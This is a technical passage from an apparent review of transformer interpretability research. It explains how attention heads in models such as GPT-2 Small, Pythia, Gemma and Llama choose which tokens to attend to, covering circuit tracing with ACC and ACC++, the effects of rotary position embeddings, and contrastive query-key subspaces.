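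In 2022, Wang, Variengien and colleagues traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 heads. They used path patching, which replaces what one component sends to another with what it would have sent on a different prompt, and measures the effect on the output. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) summarises the circuit's connections. Some heads detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before. Others, called S-Inhibition heads, carry this information to the final "to", where it becomes part of the queries of the Name Mover heads. The Name Mover heads then attend to "Mary" more than to "John" and copy "Mary" to the output.

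The cause of the Name Movers' attention is thus largely on the query side, and a graph with frozen attention would leave it out. Path patching finds this cause, but each question requires a suitable second prompt, and not every prompt has one.

Chen and colleagues checked these connections without intervening on the model. Their method, UNPACK, divides credit for a prediction among the model's components, separately for queries, keys and values. Across 100 prompts, they ranked the earlier heads that fed the Name Mover heads. An S-Inhibition head appeared on the query side every time, with a median rank of first, but on the key side only 48 percent of the time, with a median rank of tenth. Because UNPACK assumes that queries, keys and values get equal shares of the credit, these results show which heads feed the queries but don't measure how much the queries matter.

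They also found components with a large contribution but no apparent connection to the task. Components in the first layer ranked high on IOI prompts and just as high on control prompts in which no name repeats. Heads from the known circuit in the third to seventh layers, by contrast, appeared 30 to 70 percentage points less often on the controls. The first layer seems to act like a constant across prompts. A list of contributions does not separate such constants from causes specific to the task, so a matched control was needed here.

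### Breaking the QK matrix into ordered directions

Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, looked for a way to trace the IOI circuit from a single run of the model, with no second prompt. They started from the weights. The rows of W_Q and W_K are poor candidates for interpretation because, as noted in the previous section, the scores do not determine them. Singular value decomposition avoids this by working on the product:

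W_QK = sum over k of σ_k u_k v_k^T

The u's are perpendicular directions on the query side, the v's are perpendicular directions on the key side, and the singular values σ_k give the strength of each comparison. As long as no two singular values are equal, there is only one such decomposition, apart from flipping the signs of a u and its v together. In GPT-2 Small it has 64 terms per head, and the score becomes

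s_ij = sum over k of σ_k (x_i · u_k)(v_k · x_j)

leaving out the scaling factor. (GPT-2 also adds constants to its queries and keys, which Franco and Crovella absorb by giving every vector an extra coordinate equal to 1.)

Most of the 64 terms did not matter for any given score. Franco and Crovella kept the fewest terms that add up to at least the total. If the terms were 6, 3, 1, −1 and −2, the total would be 7, and they would keep the 6 and the 3. On 256 IOI prompts, they applied this rule wherever a head put more than half its attention on one token other than the first. They typically kept 20 terms or fewer, and often only two or three. The terms they kept depended on the prompt, so the model's weights alone would not have been enough to choose them.

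### Relative attention and the search for causes

A score still says nothing about competition, so Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, replaced it with a quantity they call relative attention. For n available positions, it is the score on j minus the average score on all the others:

r_ij = s_ij − (1/(n−1)) × (sum of s_ik over all k other than j)

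Their poster, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, sets out the search, which they call attention-causal communication, or ACC. It goes as follows:

1. Choose a head and a pair of positions i and j where it attends.
2. Split r_ij into one term for each singular direction, and keep the fewest terms that add up to at least r_ij. The directions in these terms span a small subspace.
3. Split the residual stream into the outputs of the earlier components, and work out how much each adds to r_ij through that subspace. Again keep the fewest that reach the total.
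4. Treat each head among these components as a new starting point, and repeat.

Steps 2 and 3 are possible because relative attention, unlike attention weights, is a sum of scores, so it divides exactly among directions and components.

If the attention weight on j is greater than 1/n, an equal share, then r_ij is positive, though r_ij can also be positive when the weight is smaller. If r_ij were zero or less, j would score no higher than the average of the other positions. Because the exponential curve bends upwards, the average of the others' exponentials is at least the exponential of their average score, so j would get no more than an equal share. Removing enough contributions to bring r_ij down to zero therefore stops the head from giving j more than an equal share, and the components that ACC selects are always enough to do that.

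The converse is not guaranteed. Suppose that among 20 positions, j scores 3, one other scores 10 and the rest score 0. Then j gets less than 0.1 percent of the weight. Relative attention on j is still positive, at about 2.5, because averaging dilutes the one high score.

The same limitation makes ACC select too many causes. Suppose j scores 10, a rival scores 9, and the rest score 0. Lowering j's score by 3.9 is enough to reduce its weight to an equal share, because most of the weight shifts to the rival. But r_ij is 9.5, so ACC keeps adding causes until they account for a drop of 9.5, and many of them are unnecessary.

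Calculating relative attention for every position preserves the information about rival positions. Each value equals n/(n−1) times the difference between that position's score and the average of all the scores. Since the softmax ignores a shift common to all scores, the full row of values determines the attention pattern exactly. Information about rivals is lost when one value is used alone.

Franco and Crovella tested their selections by removing the chosen signals (what a component writes within the chosen subspace) and running the rest of the model. This changed performance on IOI, even though the residual stream stayed almost the same by cosine similarity. Removing something so small at random would normally do little, so this is good evidence that the signals matter. Franco and Crovella also found "control signals" that keep attention on the first token in GPT-2 and Gemma-2 2B. *Singular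 Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) reports that several heads use nearly identical directions for some of these signals, so the common default to the first token seems to be at least partly coordinated across heads.

### Putting the softmax back

An improved method, ACC++, drops the linear stand-in (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026, *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*). It treats every pairing of an earlier component with a singular direction as a candidate cause. For a head in the tenth layer of GPT-2 Small, this gives about 7,500 candidates on the query side. ACC++ uses integrated gradients to rank the candidates by their effect on the true weight A_ij. It then removes them in order, starting with the highest-ranked, and recalculates the whole softmax each time until A_ij falls below a threshold. On the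 key side, it removes candidates from all the competing positions together.

This procedure handles some of the redundancy described above. If two signals each add 10 to the score on j, removing either one leaves the weight near one, so ACC++ continues and removes both. The procedure targets the weight on one position, so it also detects the drop in weight from ablating one token's key when another token has the same value vector. As a result, the circuit may include a head's choice of token even where a different choice would have provided the same information.

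The resulting circuits are much smaller. On IOI, the average sizes were:

| Model | Components, ACC | Components, ACC++ | Connections, ACC | Connections, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |

The cut is largest for Gemma, where ACC's average circuit had more than 7,000 connections for a one-word answer. Most of the remaining signals use only one singular direction.

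Because ACC++ needs only one run per prompt, Franco and colleagues could compare circuits across many versions of the task. They used 15 wordings and put the two names in either order. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits fell into two clear groups according to the order of the names, and wording made little difference. In Pythia-160M, the circuits grouped mainly by wording. A circuit averaged over all the prompts would have blurred these differences.

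The signals that reach one Name Mover head in GPT-2 Small, the tenth head of the tenth layer, depend on whether the right answer is the first or second name in the prompt. Given "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads write a signal onto "Kelly" that an automatic labelling procedure describes as "second item in a parallel pair". An S-Inhibition head writes a matching signal at "to", and the Name Mover attends to "Kelly" because the two match. This can't work when the right answer is the first name, and the head then receives quite different signals, with vaguer labels such as "structural or sequence-completing token".

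This fits what Ge and colleagues found with sparse autoencoders when they swapped the names. The agreement is encouraging because sparse autoencoders learn their directions from activations, while the other method takes them from the weights.

Franco and colleagues also traced IOI in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese in a multilingual model, mGPT. The circuits grouped first by the order of the names and then by language, and related languages had more similar circuits. The correlation with a measure of grammatical distance was 0.83, though four languages give only six pairs to compare.

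ACC++ stops tracing at MLP layers. If an MLP layer wrote the signal that caused a head to attend to a token, the circuit includes that layer but not whatever caused it to write the signal. The threshold also comes from a rule of thumb, and a different threshold would give circuits of a different size.

### Whether the directions mean anything

There is no obvious reason for singular vectors to correspond to anything a person would recognise. They are perpendicular to each other by definition, but a model with more features than dimensions can't make all its features perpendicular.

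Franco and colleagues studied a small artificial model that has to store 20 features in 10 dimensions. Without an attention head, the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. They then added a head and trained it to attend when one particular feature was present in the query and another in the key. The head's W_QK developed a single large singular value, whose left and right singular vectors matched those two features. These two features also became perpendicular to all the rest. With 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs to match, all 20 pairs lined up with singular vectors.

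They also proved that a head trained to detect one pair of features will match them exactly if all the features together are spread evenly in every direction. Real features are not spread evenly, but when the researchers made their artificial features about as uneven as GPT-2's, the average cosine similarity was still above 0.75.

In a real model nobody knows the true features in advance, so the researchers tested a consequence of the theory. If singular vectors match features, and only a few relevant features are present, a few singular directions should account for relative attention. In Pythia-160M's IOI heads, one to four directions were typically enough by the end of training, fewer than at the start. Randomly rotating the directions while keeping the singular values destroyed the effect, and the largest contributions often came from directions with small singular values. So the effect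 isn't just a result of each W_QK having a few dominant terms. The evidence is still indirect, because it shows that the directions are special to the model but not that they are meaningful to a person.

ACC++ offers a more direct test. Franco, Rohr and colleagues had a language model describe each signal from the texts where it was strongest, and a judge model decide which of a mixed set of texts fitted the description. They counted a signal as interpretable if the judge accepted its strongest texts more often than random ones, after correcting for multiple tests. By this standard, 63 percent of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 Small, 50 percent in Pythia-160M and 31 percent in Gemma-2 2B. The judge's median accuracy was 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60 respectively, compared with 0.76 in earlier work on SAE features.

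A description only has to beat chance to pass, and the descriptions of more than two thirds of the signals in the largest of the three models did not. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) have since also treated singular vectors as features that can be labeled automatically, in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, which covers ten models with up to 32 billion parameters.

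This approach would fail for some comparisons even with perfect labels. In the simplified version of Claude 3.5 Haiku's line-width comparison, the character count and line width are points on a circle, and the head adds the product of their cosines to the product of their sines with equal weight. The two singular values are therefore equal, so rotating both pairs of axes by the same angle doesn't change any score. No single direction has a meaning of its own, because the head needs both directions to compare positions on the circle.

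## Attention that depends on the distance between tokens

An accurate list of matching features may not explain why a head attends to one token over another that matches equally well. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that they "ignored the effect of positional information" when explaining why "Sally" attends to "Aunt" and not to some earlier title. In models with rotary position embeddings (RoPE), distance can affect the contribution of every feature pair.

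### The same two features at different distances

For a key d tokens back, RoPE puts a rotation R_d between the query and key weights, which turns each pair of coordinates through an angle proportional to d. If the query and key are identical vectors of length 1 in a single pair of coordinates, their dot product is 1 with no rotation, 0 after a 90-degree rotation, and −1 after a 180-degree rotation. At 30 degrees per token, the score is 0 at three tokens back, −1 at six, and 1 again at twelve. The same two features therefore raise the attention score at some distances and lower it at others.

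Conversely, suppose the key starts out 90 degrees ahead of the query. They score 0 at distance 0, so the features behind them seem unrelated, but when the key is three tokens back, the rotation aligns them and they score 1.

The plain matrix W_QK is exact only at distance zero. *SVD-Attention* (2026) decomposes it in Llama-2-7B as an approximation. For a feature pair, the plain matrix can give a value with the wrong size or even the wrong sign at the distance where the head used that pair.

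Gopalakrishnan, Csordás and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" with Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding*, give the general rule. Each pair of coordinates in a query or key has a length and an angle, and contributes

(query length) × (key length) × cos(θd + query angle − key angle)

where θ is the rotation per token. The content of the two tokens sets both the lengths and the angles. It therefore affects how strongly the pair responds and also the distance at which the response peaks.

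Gopalakrishnan and colleagues tested whether this makes some tasks hard to learn. They trained small transformers on problems such as finding the letter three places to the left of "z" in a string, which requires locating "z" by content and then counting. The models averaged 11 percent accuracy with RoPE and 95 percent with PoPE, an alternative in which content sets only the lengths. The difference was much smaller on ordinary text, where PoPE lowered the perplexity of a 774-million-parameter model from 15.85 to 15.45.

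### Fast and slow rotations

How much distance matters depends on which coordinates a feature uses. Standard RoPE rotates the fastest pair of coordinates by 1 radian (57 degrees) per token and the slowest by about 1/10,000 of a radian. A perfect match in the fastest pair scores 1 at distance zero, 0.54 one token away and −0.42 two tokens away. In the slowest pair, it still scores 0.995 a thousand tokens away. Ignoring distance would cause little error if a head compared content only in the slow pairs.

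Some evidence suggests that models favour this arrangement. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, measured the average length of each coordinate pair in the queries and keys of Gemma 7B. The slow pairs were much longer at every layer, so they can affect the score more. The researchers suspect that these pairs carry meaning, though length only sets an upper limit on a pair's contribution. Franco and colleagues found that a small artificial model learned to use slow pairs for features whose match shouldn't depend on distance.

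Some models leave part of each query and key unrotated, so researchers can test the two parts separately. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) did this for a head that helps match brackets, with 64 rotated and 192 unrotated coordinates. The head's largest attention weight fell on the matching opening bracket in 17.57 percent of cases. This fell to 15.27 percent with only the unrotated coordinates, and to 0.041 percent with only the rotated ones. Replacing the key at that bracket with one from a different type of bracket, at the same position, cut the average attention there by 65.5 percent. This head depends mostly on content, so a list of feature pairs that ignored distance would lose little.

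### Heads that attend at a fixed offset

In other heads, attention depends almost entirely on the distance between tokens. If a head always attends two tokens back, its attention pattern forms a diagonal line when drawn as a grid with queries down the side and keys along the top. In *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call these slash-dominant heads and look for them in Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

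They ran each model on 500 prompts, each cut to 6,000 tokens, from LongBench v2, a collection of long-document tasks. For every head and offset, they averaged the attention weight from each token to the token at that offset, excluding the first four positions, which often receive unusually large weights. A head qualified if the average was at least 0.1.

All three models have such heads at offsets from 0 (the token itself) to 4. They are common at offsets 0 and 1. In Gemma's last layer, 12 of the 16 heads qualify at offset 0. At offset 4, Gemma and Llama3 have one each and Qwen2.5 has three.

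The threshold is low, so not every qualifying head concentrates its attention on a single offset. One head in Gemma's first layer gives the previous token 0.904 of its attention on average. Another head qualifies at every offset from 1 to 4, with averages of 0.302, 0.197 and 0.101 at offsets 2, 3 and 4, so it is better described as attending to recent tokens.

To see whether the pattern depends on the text, Cheng and colleagues repeated the measurement on tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. The diagonals persisted, and most became stronger. They also tested which rotations matter by leaving some coordinate pairs unrotated, about a tenth of all the pairs at a time, taken from the fast, medium or slow third. These are the average weights at the offset for five of the heads:

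| Head | Offset | Ordinary text | Random tokens | Some fast pairs unrotated | Some slow pairs unrotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 1st layer | 1 | 0.904 | 0.999 | 0.043 | 0.902 |
| Gemma, 20th layer | 1 | 0.364 | 0.741 | 0.282 | 0.282 |
| Llama3, 15th layer | 1 | 0.516 | 0.701 | 0.077 | 0.515 |
| Qwen2.5, 22nd layer | 1 | 0.699 | 0.840 | 0.114 | 0.693 |
| Qwen2.5, 7th layer | 4 | 0.114 | 0.049 | 0.076 | 0.114 |

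The increase on random tokens suggests that content still has some influence. In the second row, something in ordinary text that random tokens mostly lack seems to draw attention away from the previous token. The last row is an exception, because its diagonal is weak on ordinary text and even weaker on random tokens.

### How the diagonal arises

Cheng and colleagues took a head's queries for all the tokens in a text, before rotation, and measured what share of their total squared length lies along a single direction. They did the same for the keys. If the share is close to 1, the set of vectors is nearly rank one, meaning they point almost the same way whatever the token. In each model, the average share across the slash-dominant heads was above 0.9 for the queries, the keys or both. Other heads had lower averages.

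A head's queries can lie mostly along one direction even when W_QK has a high rank. For the Qwen2.5 head in the 22nd layer, capturing 95 percent of the query weight matrix takes 109 of its 128 dimensions, so the comparison looks complicated from the weights alone. But 96 percent of the squared length of the queries that the head produces lies along one direction. In the residual stream that the head reads, the largest direction accounts for only 24 percent.

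Cheng and colleagues could explain how varied inputs produce such uniform queries and keys in the first layer. Token embeddings in Gemma and Llama3 share a common component, and the heads' weights pick it out. Qwen2.5 adds learned constants to its queries and keys, and the researchers attribute the uniformity there to the size of these constants.

If every token has the same query and the same key, content can't distinguish one position from another. The score then depends only on distance:

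s_ij = sum over l of A_l cos(θ_l d + φ_l)

Here θ_l is the rotation speed of the l-th coordinate pair, and the strength A_l and starting angle φ_l are nearly constant for the head. Each pair adds a wave to the score, which peaks where the waves line up. Two waves of equal strength illustrate this. One turns at 1 radian per token, the other turns at half that speed, and both peak one token back.

| Distance | Fast wave | Slower wave | Sum |
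|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 1.42 |
| 4 | −0.99 | 0.07 | −0.92 |
| 7 | 0.96 | −0.99 | −0.03 |
| 14 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 1.88 |

The fast wave alone would favor distances 1 and 7 almost equally. The slower wave removes the preference for 7, but the two waves nearly coincide again at 14, so a head needs more than two to attend reliably one token back. Qwen2.5 has 64 speeds available and Gemma has 128. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) also found that the positional preference of previous-token heads in RoPE models peaks one token back and oscillates at greater distances.

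Barbero and colleagues proved that for any query and any distance, some key makes attention peak at that distance. This contradicts the common belief that RoPE simply makes attention fade as tokens get further apart. It also explains how a head can ignore content without any special mechanism.

Cheng and colleagues' account is convincing for the sharpest heads but less complete for others. Often only the queries or only the keys are nearly uniform. In the 22nd-layer Qwen2.5 head, the main direction accounts for just 71 percent of the keys' squared length. Even at 90 percent, the varying part is typically a third as long as the constant part, which could change the scores noticeably. The researchers credit both fast and medium rotations, but the fast ones matter far more in most of the heads they list.

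They also found diagonals at offsets between 500 and 5,000 in Llama3 and Qwen2.5, using a much lower threshold of 0.001. One Qwen2.5 head gives an average weight of 0.0075 to the token 2,294 positions back, and 0.023 when the input is random tokens. They excluded offsets from 5 to 499 because content and position are too hard to separate there. Many of the names and phrases that a text refers back to fall in that range, so the study provides little evidence about how distance affects ordinary content matching.

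Previous-token attention doesn't have to come from a single head, either. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) traces it to two weight components that span several heads.

### Positional kernels in GPT-2

Position is easier to separate from content in GPT-2 Small, which adds a position vector to each token's embedding. Each first-layer key would be exactly the sum of a content part and a position part if the model didn't first rescale the combined vector by its length, which depends on both. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) replaces that length with estimates that allow the two parts to be separated.

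The score is then a content term plus a position term. The softmax takes exponentials, which turn the sum into a product:

A_ij ≈ (kernel_j × content_j) / (sum of kernel_k × content_k over all positions k)

The kernel is the attention pattern the head would have if all the keys had the same content. Suppose it gives three positions weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the content factors are 1, 1 and 4. The products are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.8, and dividing each by their sum gives final weights of 0.31, 0.19 and 0.50. The last token has the smallest kernel weight but gets the most attention because its content factor is four times as large as the others.

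Gibson found three kinds of positional kernel in the first layer. Some heads favour nearby tokens, some spread their attention widely with a slow decline over distance, and some attend about equally to the whole text. The kernels change little with the current token or its place in the text. For the six heads with slowly declining attention that Gibson examined, the approximation typically put about 5 percent of the attention on the wrong positions.

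Because these six heads average over many tokens, the sum in the denominator stays fairly steady within a text. Gibson took the sum's value from one sample text and used it to predict what the heads contribute to individual MLP neurons. This revealed, for example, a neuron that distinguishes British from American English. On 1,000 web texts, the predicted and true contributions had a median correlation of 0.95.

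The predictions are worse for texts with an unusual proportion of common words such as "the" and "of", because several of the heads attend unusually strongly or weakly to those words. Two heads have outlying denominators on program code, and the method consistently underestimates the contributions on a passage from the Bible.

Gibson leaves out RoPE models for a more basic reason. With RoPE, a head could attend more to one token than to another at even positions and do the reverse at odd ones. It might also act as an induction head at some positions and behave differently at others. A preliminary look at Pythia, a family of models that use RoPE, could not rule this out. So there may be no single kernel to multiply by a content factor.

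### What changes in a list of feature pairs

Kamath and colleagues describe QK attribution for attention without rotary embeddings, and say that the basic idea extends to other common designs. The extension is simple to write down. For a query-side feature with direction a and a key-side feature with direction c, R_d goes between the two weight matrices:

a^T W_Q^T R_d W_K c

When attention depends on the distance between tokens, each pair of query and key features has a score that varies with distance instead of a single score. A list of feature pairs calculated for one pair of tokens gives the scores at only one distance, so it doesn't show whether the same features would match at other distances.

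The constants also matter more. The term that pairs a query-side feature with the key-side constant no longer cancels in the softmax, because its contribution to the score now varies with distance. In a slash-dominant head, the largest term could well be the one that pairs the two constants, which would explain the diagonal attention pattern without any recognisable feature.

A query-side feature can also select the distance by itself. In *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on a task in which the token "2" means "look two tokens back". They showed that a head can do this if all keys point the same way and each number turns the query by a different angle, and found a similar arrangement in the trained model. Attention in this case depends heavily on the query's content but hardly at all on the key's. A second task,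 which required matching letters, produced heads that attend by content instead of position, and the models could solve it on much longer sequences than they could the number task.

ACC++, the method that Franco and colleagues used to trace circuits through attention, replaces each token's vector with one that already includes the RoPE rotation, so that a single W_QK gives the exact score. They proved that this is possible under mild conditions on the weights, and used it on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. The vectors now depend on position, however, so the same information written at a different position can fall along different singular directions.

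This leaves at least three possible explanations for why "Sally" attends to "Aunt". The head may always favour the previous token, so that it would attend to "Aunt" even without the match between name and title, which adds only a little. It may match names with titles at any distance and have a separate preference for nearby tokens. Or the match itself may be strongest when the title comes immediately before the name. Urrutia and colleagues classify heads by shuffling the tokens and checking whether the attention stays at the same positions or follows the tokens. Shuffling the tokens here, and then moving "Aunt" gradually further from "Sally", would help distinguish these explanations.

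## Finding the subspaces where queries and keys match

Moving "Aunt" away from "Sally" tests one possible cause of attention while keeping the rest of the text the same. The same kind of comparison can show where a match takes place inside a head's query and key vectors. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) uses it to find the few directions along which a head compares one chosen property, such as whether a word names a fruit. The method requires examples where the property matches and examples where it doesn't, but no trained dictionary of features.

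### Subtracting one average from another

Write q_i = W_Q x_i for the query vector at position i and k_j = W_K x_j for the key vector at position j. The matrix q_i k_j^T holds every product of a query coordinate with a key coordinate, and its diagonal adds up to the dot product behind the attention score. The method has four steps:

1. Collect query-key pairs that share the property, and average q k^T over them. Call the result C+.
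2. Collect pairs that do not share it but are otherwise similar, and average again to get C−.
3. Subtract: ΔC = C+ − C−.
4. Apply singular value decomposition, ΔC = sum over m of σ_m u_m v_m^T, and keep the largest terms until their squared singular values reach 99 percent of the total.

The number of terms kept is the estimated rank of the property. The u's span the part of query space that represents it, and the v's span the corresponding part of key space. Franco and Crovella applied the same decomposition to W_QK, so their directions depend only on the model's weights, while the directions here also depend on the examples.

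Suppose a head compares grammatical number. Let z be +1 for a singular word and −1 for a plural one, and suppose each word has the query (2z, 1) and the key (3z, 1). The second coordinate is the same for every word.

| Query word | Key word | q k^T, row by row | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| singular | singular | (6, 2), (3, 1) | 7 |
| plural | plural | (6, −2), (−3, 1) | 7 |
| singular | plural | (−6, 2), (−3, 1) | −5 |
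| plural | singular | (−6, −2), (3, 1) | −5 |

Averaging the first two rows gives C+ = (6, 0), (0, 1). Averaging the last two gives C− = (−6, 0), (0, 1). The difference, ΔC, is (12, 0), (0, 0), which has a single nonzero singular value, so the property has rank one and lies along the first coordinate for both queries and keys. The second coordinate adds 1 to every dot product, so it cancels in the difference. The 12 is the gap between the average dot products, 7 and −5. The diagonal of ΔC always adds up to that gap.

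Step 2 takes the most work. If the matching words in the examples were also closer together than the non-matching ones, ΔC would mix number with distance, and the decomposition could not separate them.

### A model with known answers

Lee and colleagues first tried the method on small models trained on an artificial task. Each item in a list carries two hidden variables and a label, and a selector carries the hidden variables of one of the items. To report that item's label, the model must attend from the selector to the item that matches on both variables. The researchers chose how many dimensions each variable had, so they knew what rank the method should find.

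The method found the right ranks as long as the two variables together fit into the head's 8 or 16 dimensions. Swapping two items' keys within the recovered subspaces moved attention from one item to the other, and swapping them within random subspaces of the same size moved attention less.

The estimates went wrong when the variables needed more dimensions than the head had. For example, two five-dimensional variables need ten dimensions, so in an eight-dimensional head they have to share some. Lee and colleagues found that such heads mix the two variables, and suggest that the softmax makes this tolerable because the right item only has to score highest. They leave open how often heads in language models mix variables this way, which matters because nobody knows the true ranks in a real model and so can't check the estimates against them.

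Even with enough room, the head compared each coordinate of a continuous variable separately. The model therefore made several independent comparisons for what the researchers had defined as one property.

### Categories of things

For language models, Lee and colleagues started with heads whose function other researchers had already described. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model lists of objects, each followed by a question such as which one is a fruit. Some heads in the middle layers attended from the last token to the fruit. They then copied a head's query vector from a prompt asking for a fruit into a prompt asking for a vehicle in a different list. The head's attention moved from the vehicle to the fruit in that list.

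Replacing the query of one head often had little effect on the answer, because other heads counteracted the change. Replacing the queries of a whole set of these heads led the model to choose the item that fitted the copied query in 86 percent of prompts. The same heads worked nearly as well for people's professions (84 percent), less well for nationalities (50 percent), and hardly at all for rhymes (4 percent). The query evidently encodes the category to look for, at least when the category is based on meaning.

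Lee and colleagues looked for the directions behind this in two smaller models, Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct. They wrote 2,000 prompts with lists of at least five items per category, and chose the three heads that most favoured the requested items. For each category, they paired the query at the last token with keys of items in the requested category (positive pairs) and with keys of the other items (negative pairs).

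With fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries, each of the five matrices had rank one. Together they spanned a five-dimensional subspace, where keys clustered by category and queries aligned with the keys of the matching category.

The rank of one may be due more to the set-up than to the head. Every query used for the fruit matrix comes from a prompt about fruit, so the queries are much alike. If they were identical, ΔC would be the outer product of that query and the difference between the average fruit key and the average non-fruit key. This matrix would have rank one however complicated the head's representation of fruit is.

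Lee and colleagues got better evidence from an intervention. On 1,000 new lists, they swapped the five-dimensional part of the keys between an item in the requested category and an item in another category. Much of the attention moved to the other item, far more than when they swapped a random five-dimensional part. Some stayed on the original item, so the heads must also use something outside those five dimensions.

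### Which item is in which box

A harder case is binding, or keeping track of which things belong together. Given "The apple is in Box O. The banana is in Box Z" and a question about the banana, a model has to use the text to connect "banana" with "Z", because general knowledge about bananas doesn't help.

*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) distinguishes three ways a model can retrieve the box paired with "banana". A positional mechanism finds that the banana was in the second pair and retrieves the second box. A lexical mechanism looks for the box whose representation contains "banana". A reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer itself, which the model computed in an earlier step. It is needed when the answer comes before the word in the question, as in "Tim loves tea" followed by "Who loves tea?" The representation of "Tim" can't contain "tea", because each token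 can attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues found a mixture of all three mechanisms in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They built pairs of prompts in which each mechanism would lead to a different answer, then copied the last token's residual stream from one prompt into the other. In lists of 20 groups with three items each, Gemma-2 2B followed the positional signal for groups near the beginning or end. For groups in the middle, that signal spread over neighbouring groups and accounted for only about 20 percent of the answers.

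These experiments show which signals reach the last token. Lee and colleagues looked for two of these signals, order and item identity, in the queries and keys of particular heads. They used 3,000 prompts, each with nine item-box pairs, and kept the nine heads that attended to the correct box at least 30 percent of the time (chance is 11 percent). They took the query from the last token and the keys from the box labels.

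To find the subspace for order, they paired the query with the box in the same place as the item in question, and subtracted pairs with boxes in other places. They asked about the same item every time and shuffled the order between prompts. The correct box also holds the item in question, so information about that item's identity could get into the matrix. They tested on different items to guard against this.

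To isolate the item's identity, they copied each prompt and replaced the item, so "jam" in Box Z became "pen" in Box Z. Positive pairs use the box from the original prompt, and negative pairs use the same box from the copy. The box's label and place in the list are the same in both, so only the item can explain the difference.

Order usually had rank 2 or 3 and identity had rank 9 or 10, out of 128 dimensions in a Llama head. The rank for order is low, since nine places in the list would allow a rank of about eight. This fits the blurring that Gur-Arieh and colleagues saw, because nine places represented in three dimensions can't all be perpendicular to one another, and neighbours are likely to overlap.

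In 1,000 test prompts, Lee and colleagues swapped the keys of the correct box and another box within these subspaces. Swapping them in either subspace alone moved some of the attention, and swapping them in both moved most of it. Swaps in random subspaces of the same size had a negligible effect. So about a dozen dimensions largely determine which box these heads attend to.

The roles of queries and keys may differ between models. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, added a step in which two boxes swap contents before the question. In Gemma models, they found a clear binding signal in both the queries and the keys of the relevant heads, but in Llama models most of the signal was in the keys.

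### How much of the score this accounts for

The subspaces also give a way to itemise a score. Lee and colleagues project the query onto the order directions, project what is left onto the identity directions, and keep the rest as a remainder:

s_ij = (q_order · k_j + q_identity · k_j + q_rest · k_j) / sqrt(d_head)

The parts add up exactly, but if the two subspaces overlap, whatever they share is counted in the order part because that part comes first.

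They show the result for one example sentence and don't report an average share. In that example, identity contributes more than order, perhaps only because its subspace is larger, and a visible part of the scores remains unexplained. The breakdown also reveals errors that could be hidden in the attention pattern. The order part contributes to the score of one wrong box, and the identity part contributes to the score of another.

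The size of the remainder is hard to interpret by itself, because any amount it adds equally to every box cancels in the softmax. Only the part that varies between boxes is missing from the explanation, so the interventions are a better guide to how complete the explanation is.

### Having to know what to look for

The main limitation, which Lee and colleagues acknowledge, is that someone has to choose a property to search for before using the method. They searched for order and identity because earlier work had already found those signals. A reflexive pointer would be left in the remainder, along with any other property they hadn't thought to search for.

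For some heads, this requirement makes the method unusable. Nobody would have thought to build example pairs to test whether the word "a" carries information about Zambia, as it did in one of the samples from Claude 3.5 Haiku. And for the head that selects "relevant content", we don't know which pairs count as a match, so we can't build the examples. A list of SAE feature pairs can at least include matches we didn't expect.

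Lee and colleagues would like to decompose query-key space without supervision, but they expect the results to be hard to interpret. Two components might both make a head attend to the same token, and it would then be unclear how to tell what each one represents.

### Testing a summary on unfamiliar data

Suppose we do have a handful of dimensions that reproduce a head's attention on thousands of examples. It is tempting to treat them as a description of the head. An early result, first posted in 2023, gives a reason for caution. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, simplified the queries and keys of small transformers, put the simplified versions back into the models, and compared the behaviour on familiar and unfamiliar data. (Friedman also led the later work on extracting rules from GPT-2 Small.)

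Their first models had two layers with one head each and read strings of balanced brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep. The task was to predict the right closing bracket. The head in the second layer does this by attending to the most recent bracket that is still open, which it finds by comparing nesting depths.

The researchers simplified this head in two ways, using queries and keys from 1,000 training strings. They either projected all the vectors onto the few directions in which they were largest, or sorted them into clusters and replaced each vector with the centre of its cluster. They then compared the simplified and original models on three kinds of string: bracket arrangements that had occurred in training (with different bracket types), new arrangements, and strings nested more deeply than any in training.

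On familiar arrangements, the four-dimensional version made the same prediction as the original model nearly every time. On new arrangements, the original was still almost always right, but the four-dimensional version often disagreed with it, so an analyst who relied on that version would have underestimated the original model.

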